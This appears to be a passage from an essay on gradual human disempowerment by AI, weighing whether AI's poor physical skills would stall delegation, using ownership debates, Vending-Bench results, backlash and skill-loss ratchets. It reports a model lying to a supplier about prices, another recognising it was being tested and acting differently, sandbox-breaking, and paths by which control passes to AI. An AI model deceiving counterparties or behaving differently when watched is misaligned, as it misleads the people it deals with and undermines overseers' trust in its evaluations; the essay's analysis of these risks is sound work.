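Each q is between 0 and 1, where 1 means the step went perfectly. Suppose a job has nine office steps of quality 0.9 and one physical step, done by a builder. The office steps multiply to 0.39, so a better builder who raises the quality of the physical step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.039 to the output. If AI raises the office steps to 0.99 each, they multiply to 0.91, and the same improvement by the builder adds 0.091, more than twice as much.

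Cheaper office work would also shift spending towards physical work. Suppose a building job costs $100, of which $40 pays for design and administration and $60 for people on site. If AI cuts the cost of design and administration to $1, the job costs $61, and 98% of that goes to people on site. If customers spend as much as before, they buy 64% more building work. That would create almost enough site jobs for all the office staff who lost theirs, assuming that both kinds of job pay the same and that the office staff could do site work.

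The argument depends on customers wanting that much more. If they buy only 20% more, there are 72 site jobs for every 100 people who used to work in the office or on site. The displaced office workers then compete for the site jobs and push wages down, even though none of those jobs has been automated.

Firms can depend on workers without giving them any control. A delivery company needs its couriers, for example, but they decide almost nothing if an app assigns every delivery. A society could pay its builders and nurses well while AI decided what to build, whom to hire and which patients to treat first.

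This reply is only partly right, because being needed gives people influence. Nurses who make no decisions can still strike. But workers can block a decision by striking more easily than they can make one. To strike, they also have to agree on what is wrong and organise, which is harder if AI shapes what they read and hear.

In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise, as people do the tasks that machines can't, and then collapse before automation is complete. The weak-link argument describes the period of rising wages. AI's poor physical skills would make that period last longer, and physical workers might do better during it than they do now.

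### Would owners keep control?

Tom Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if AI does all the work, people will own the companies, land and computers. People's wages would disappear, but the income would go to the owners, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. On this view, people who hand decisions to AI lose no more control than people who hire a fund manager.

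*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers some support by arguing that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, an airline passenger controls where she goes, although she can't fly the plane.

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments that owning shares and collecting taxes both depend on a state that enforces the rules, so people would rely more on the state just as it came to need them less. Davidson responded that property already depends completely on the state. Another commenter, writing on Kulveit's behalf, said the difference is that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

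That answer is weaker if AI stays bad at physical work, because people can still earn wages. Defenders of the stall argument can therefore combine the two objections, since clumsy robots would make owners less dependent on the state's goodwill.

Kulveit also answers that an owner can lose control while keeping formal ownership. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the monarch had a lot of influence over customs duties and could spend the money, but today's monarch has almost no such influence. A commenter objected that British kings lost their power through civil war, a beheading and the threat of more violence, which is closer to a violent takeover than to gradual disempowerment. That is a good point about how the change happened, but the example still shows that formal ownership can last for centuries after control is lost.

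The ownership objection also applies only to people who own a lot. Davidson accepts that the income would go to a small fraction of people and expects economic power to become very concentrated. The commenter who wrote for Kulveit noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way at the time to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Could people take the decisions back?

Even widespread delegation to AI can be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that surviving people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI does not by itself meet that standard, since people routinely delegate while keeping the power to change the goals and the rules.

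GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025) assumes that developers have learned to build AI that shuts down when asked, and describes eight ways people could still permanently lose control. Four people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* supervised the project.

One way control could pass to AI is that shutting it down becomes too expensive. Suppose a supermarket chain has let AI do its purchasing for ten years and no longer employs buyers. Switching the AI off would cost $50 million in empty shelves and training, while its bad decisions cost $3 million a year. The chain would need almost 17 years to recover the cost of taking purchasing back, so it probably never will, even though it legally could.

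Firms that fear losing ground to competitors may also keep the formal right to overrule their AI but never use it. They could agree to limit their reliance on AI, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. GideonF adds that owners may choose to give up the ability to switch an AI off, for example because they have become attached to it or believe it deserves rights.

These are possible mechanisms, not findings. Some require AI to be better than people at running things, which a believer in the stall argument denies. The supermarket example doesn't, because that firm has lost the people who knew how to do the job.

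In the comments, David Manheim objects that disempowerment must mean losing control that people have now. Even today, a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre. He argues that companies already ignore laws and that power is already concentrated, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that he tends to see disempowerment as a continuation of older trends, whereas Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant. If Krueger is right, there may be no clear moment at which people should step in.

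### Culture is the most exposed

Of the three systems, culture looks easiest for AI to take over without physical skill. Writing, recommending and discussing things require no physical work, and an AI can measure a listener's reaction without help from staff. False claims don't make the AI less persuasive, and the platform that uses it bears little of the harm when people are misinformed. Steps 2, 3 and 4 of the stall argument are all weak when applied to culture.

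Davidson expects a correction, arguing that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. A commenter under his post adds that pro-human groups might need only a small share of the world's resources to produce equally engaging material. Such a correction is plausible for visible harms, such as addiction to a feed, but less plausible for mistaken political beliefs, because a person can hold them and still be rich and admired.

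Davidson also expects people's spending power to keep culture favorable to them. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want to buy. He gives the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he says influence what Elon Musk thinks although their owners have almost no money.

The economy is less exposed. Lending, hiring and purchasing could all pass to AI, but people who do physical work would keep some bargaining power and owners would keep their legal rights. Losses also show up in a firm's accounts, at least when the firm bears them.

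AI's lack of physical skills would protect the state most, because the state needs people to police the streets and fight. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, where the government depends less on taxpayers and tends to listen to them less. If builders and nurses still earned wages, the state would still need their taxes. But this protection is incomplete, because surveillance is digital work and armed drones can fight without dexterous hands. Soldiers and voters also form their opinions from social media feeds and chatbots, so AI could influence what a government does without holding any office.

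## Would a pause in delegation last?

Step 5 of the stall argument is that people pull back before they have lost control for good. A pause of a few years would not prevent that loss if delegation then resumed and went further. A firm that stops delegating only because AI makes too many mistakes has no reason to hold back once AI makes fewer.

### One vending machine, many models

The longest record of AI's progress at running a business comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs. An AI agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent's score is the money in its account after a simulated year. Every model takes the same test, so scores can be compared over time.

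The leading scores below come from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Andon Labs' leaderboard, and 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Period | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | $11,182 |
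| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

The top score on Vending-Bench tripled in about a year. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record scores and found a rise of $822 a month. At that rate, a model would reach $63,000, the company's estimate for a skilled person, in the summer of 2031, though that is a long extrapolation from one year of data. But a model doesn't have to match a skilled person to be worth using, especially if it is cheap to run. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as Astra and cost $104 to run for the whole year, compared with $810 for Astra.

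The kinds of failure have changed too. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested the models of early 2025 on the original version of the simulation. All of them had runs that failed because they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 still trusted its suppliers too much, and in one case paid a supplier that had gone out of business. The best models now work steadily through the whole year and find good prices.

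But newer models are not always better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, less than Opus 5 or Opus 4.7. An owner who automatically switched to the latest version would have earned less, which might cause another short pause in delegation.

Higher balances in the simulation are weak evidence about real businesses. The simulated customers come to the machine by themselves, whereas the agents in MMM-Bench had to find customers and lost money in all 15 businesses. Some of the simulated profit also comes from lying. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda but told another that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might believe this once, but it could also check the claim, or stop dealing with a customer it had caught lying.

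A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in the vending-machine simulation, with $9,628. According to 新智元, it recognised the simulation, remembered details from the research paper about it, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid 40% more than others for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 suspects more often than earlier Claude models did that it is being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

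### Seeing improves faster than handling

The longest series of AI test scores on physical understanding comes from a test using flat-pack furniture. Epoch AI photographed three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly, sometimes after making a deliberate mistake. It gave AI models the photos and the manual and asked them to find any errors. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*. Epoch AI warns that results from 60 photos of three items are weak evidence about other physical tasks.

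Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* points out that the test covers checking someone else's furniture assembly, which is very different from building the furniture. But a manager mostly needs to check work, and an AI can do that from a photo a shop assistant sends.

Other spatial tests give conflicting results. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photos. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1, the best score rose from 0.36 in May 2026, when the test launched, to 0.59 that autumn. This equals the human average, though people tried only 12 of the 50 apartments. A test from Princeton University shows four indoor photos and asks which one doesn't belong to the same scene. *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准* (杨, 2026) reports that people got 83.3% right and the best model 39.7%. Most models did worse than random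 guessing. But training on this task nearly doubled their accuracy, even in rooms they had never seen, so the weakness may not last long once developers work on it.

AI models are also getting better at handling objects, but unevenly. Laurente-Ticong reports that on Artificial Analysis's test with a simulated humanoid robot, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. GPT-6 Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, it did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes into a rack. With a few more precision tasks in the set, it might not have ranked first.

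Robots also run into conditions that their tests didn't include. One company's robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet. Another company simulated warehouse workers as always going to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small error badly hurt the system's performance.

A pause in delegation would therefore probably last longest in work that needs dexterity and end sooner in management, which matters more for who has control.

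### How long could the weakness last?

LeCun doubts that language models will ever understand the world well, but his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that do. If it succeeds, the weakness that was supposed to stop delegation will disappear. The stall would therefore last only if LeCun is right about language models and his own alternative fails or takes decades. Other developers would also have to fail, and their models are already getting better at many of the tests above.

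The earlier insurance example shows why the speed of improvement matters so much. In that example, a person costs $40 a case and makes mistakes in 2% of cases, while the AI costs $1 and makes mistakes in 6%. Suppose the AI's error rate halves every year and nobody checks its work. The AI then becomes cheaper overall after about 16 months if each mistake costs the manager $10,000, and after about 19 months if each mistake costs $1 million.

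Making mistakes a hundred times as costly extends the pause by only three months, because once the AI errs as rarely as the person, it is cheaper whatever a mistake costs. If the error rate halves only every five years, the pause lasts about 6.6 years at the original cost per mistake and 7.9 years at a hundred times that cost. Liability for errors can therefore start a pause but can't prolong it much if the AI keeps improving.

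Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to equal the best AI researchers within about two years and the top experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil also gives a roughly 20% chance that AI progress will speed up enough for AI to surpass every human expert before 2029.

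On these forecasts, a pause that began now might end in about three years or last for 14. Neither Patel nor Erdil was forecasting delegation, which could come well before full automation or lag behind what AI can do. Patel changed position largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. A café can't check its bread orders as quickly or reliably, so AI's progress there may be slower.

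A fourteen-year delay would still be temporary, but it could be very valuable because governments could use it to pass laws and people could learn from early mistakes. Davidson's hope that a slow process gives people time to respond is more plausible on Erdil's timeline than on Patel's.

### Backlash as a brake

People may also resist delegation for reasons that have little to do with AI's error rate. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. Jedlička thinks their account leaves out conflict and treats people as onlookers.

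Jedlička describes several ways in which a gradual process could change direction. One starts with how people interpret events. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, he argues that whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Step 3 of the stall argument seemed to require people to trace failures correctly to AI, but a political backlash doesn't, because people can turn against AI over harm it didn't cause.

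People can then organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the weavers were. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička cites a 2026 attempt by opponents of AI to sabotage leading developers by "poisoning" the data that models learn from.

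According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value become motivated to win it back, which may strengthen such movements. An AI that told employees what to do all day might provoke this reaction even if its instructions were good. Countries also differ in their laws and labour protections, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would proceed at the same pace everywhere.

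These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but they don't show that the obstacles to it would last. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived, and he thinks current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend those companies, and he warns that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Some of the obstacles, such as strikes, work only while firms still need people.

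A backlash also fits the stall argument poorly, because it doesn't depend on AI being incompetent. Competent AI would probably replace more workers and so create more opponents. Poor world models could still help such a movement by causing embarrassing failures for it to publicise.

The most durable result of a backlash would be a law. A manager can restart an AI project as soon as a better model comes out, but a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. The 1958 American law that stopped Claudius's onion contract was still in force 67 years later. A ban on using AI to deny medical claims could likewise outlast the errors that led to it. But it would apply in only one country, and firms elsewhere could keep delegating to AI. On Vending-Bench 2, the best Chinese models are about 111 days behind the best Western ones, so a country that held back could soon face capable rivals.

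### Skills can disappear during the pause

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process they call "anticipatory disinvestment", which works in the opposite direction. When a task looks likely to be automated, firms have less reason to train people for it and young people have less reason to learn it. Firms put the money into AI instead. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary, so each step makes it harder to go back.

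This argument has no data behind it. A fall in junior hiring would be an early sign, but firms also hire fewer juniors when business is slow, so a fall alone would not prove that they expected AI to take over. The METR trials are weak evidence of dependence, since many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They may still have been able to, however, and METR did not test whether their own skills had declined.

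An invented example shows how the ratchet could work. An insurer has 100 experienced claims assessors. Ten per cent of those remaining leave each year, and training a replacement takes five years. The insurer stops taking trainees because it expects AI to do the job soon. After five years it has 59 assessors left, the AI is still not good enough, and the insurer starts training again. The first new assessors finish five years later, when only 35 of the original group remain.

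The insurer in this example never let an AI settle a claim, yet it lost most of its assessors during the pause because everyone expected the pause to end. A pause caused by AI's weakness therefore helps people keep control only if they keep training for work that a machine may soon do. Competitive pressure discourages this training because the firm pays for it now, while much of the benefit goes to society later.

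The shortage can then make a bad AI look like a good choice. With few assessors left, the insurer has to pay overtime and use people with less practice. Suppose this raises the cost of a human decision from $40 to $70 and the human error rate from 2% to 4%, while the AI stays the same. Using the AI without checks used to be cheaper than using a person only if a mistake cost the manager less than $975. Now it is cheaper up to $3,450, so delegation spreads to more serious decisions.

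Habits and connections between firms can have a similar effect. Jedlička notes that societies often get locked into a technology for reasons other than its quality, such as sunk costs, routines and the need to fit in with others. Before the American Civil War, railways in the United States used more than 20 incompatible track widths. The war helped make one of them the standard, largely regardless of whether it was the best. Similarly, if a firm's suppliers and customers all use AI agents to negotiate, the firm may be unable to go back to negotiating by phone because the others no longer have people to take the calls.

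*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the ratchet to governments. Repeated crises draw analysts away from long-term work, and officials come to see human judgment as slow and expensive. Eventually too few experts are left to challenge the AI's decisions, and rebuilding their departments would mean taking money from more urgent needs. In Sahoo's simulation, governments pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if citizens have formal ways to contest decisions. These numbers depend on assumptions about a future with very capable AI, so they are not evidence of how long a real government would have.

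Sahoo's main remedy is deliberate inefficiency. Governments would reserve some important decisions for people, even where AI might do better, because people lose the ability to deliberate when they stop practising it. They would also protect the budgets of long-term institutions from being diverted to the crisis in the news. These measures could weaken the ratchet, at least in government, but a state would have to accept slower and sometimes worse decisions for years before it benefited.

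### A failure that comes too late

The stall argument depends on poorly grounded AI failing early, but such AI might perform well for years because conditions stay normal, then fail when something unusual happens. In a small example, the network trained on shortest routes through Manhattan did almost perfectly on ordinary trips but usually failed when the researchers forced it to take unexpected turns.

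Suppose a supermarket chain lets AI do its purchasing. In a normal year, this saves $1 million compared with employing experienced buyers. About once in 20 years, a war or an epidemic disrupts supplies, and the AI loses $40 million more than the buyers would have. On average, delegation costs the chain about $1 million a year. But there is an 86% chance that no such crisis comes in the first three years, and a 60% chance that none comes in the first ten. Until a crisis comes, the accounts show only savings, and any manager who looks at them will conclude that the AI works.

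Competition makes this worse. A rival that keeps its buyers has made the better decision, but after ten quiet years it has spent $10 million more than the chain. It may have cut prices less than the chain, lost customers and closed, so the firms that could have coped with the crisis may be gone before it arrives.

The crisis would also hit many firms at once. If most chains use the same few models, those models may misjudge the shortage in the same way, and the chains may all order the wrong goods on the same day. Fable 5.2's behaviour in the vending simulation suggests that a model that has seen many staged disasters in tests might also mistake a real one for a test. Nobody knows whether this would happen, and tests are a poor way to find out.

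If AI's poor grounding causes mistakes early, delegation stalls while experienced people are still there to take over, which helps keep humans in control. If the mistakes come late, they do harm after people have already handed over the work. Jedlička compares such risks to climate change, which became clear only after economies had come to depend on fossil fuels.

A late failure could still lead people to take back control. Jedlička thinks gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time and then end in sudden unrest. Empty supermarket shelves would probably anger the public, but the chain would still need trained buyers to replace the AI. If they take five years to train, as the insurance assessors did, the chain would have to keep using the AI that failed until then, perhaps with an update that prepares it for the crisis that has just happened.
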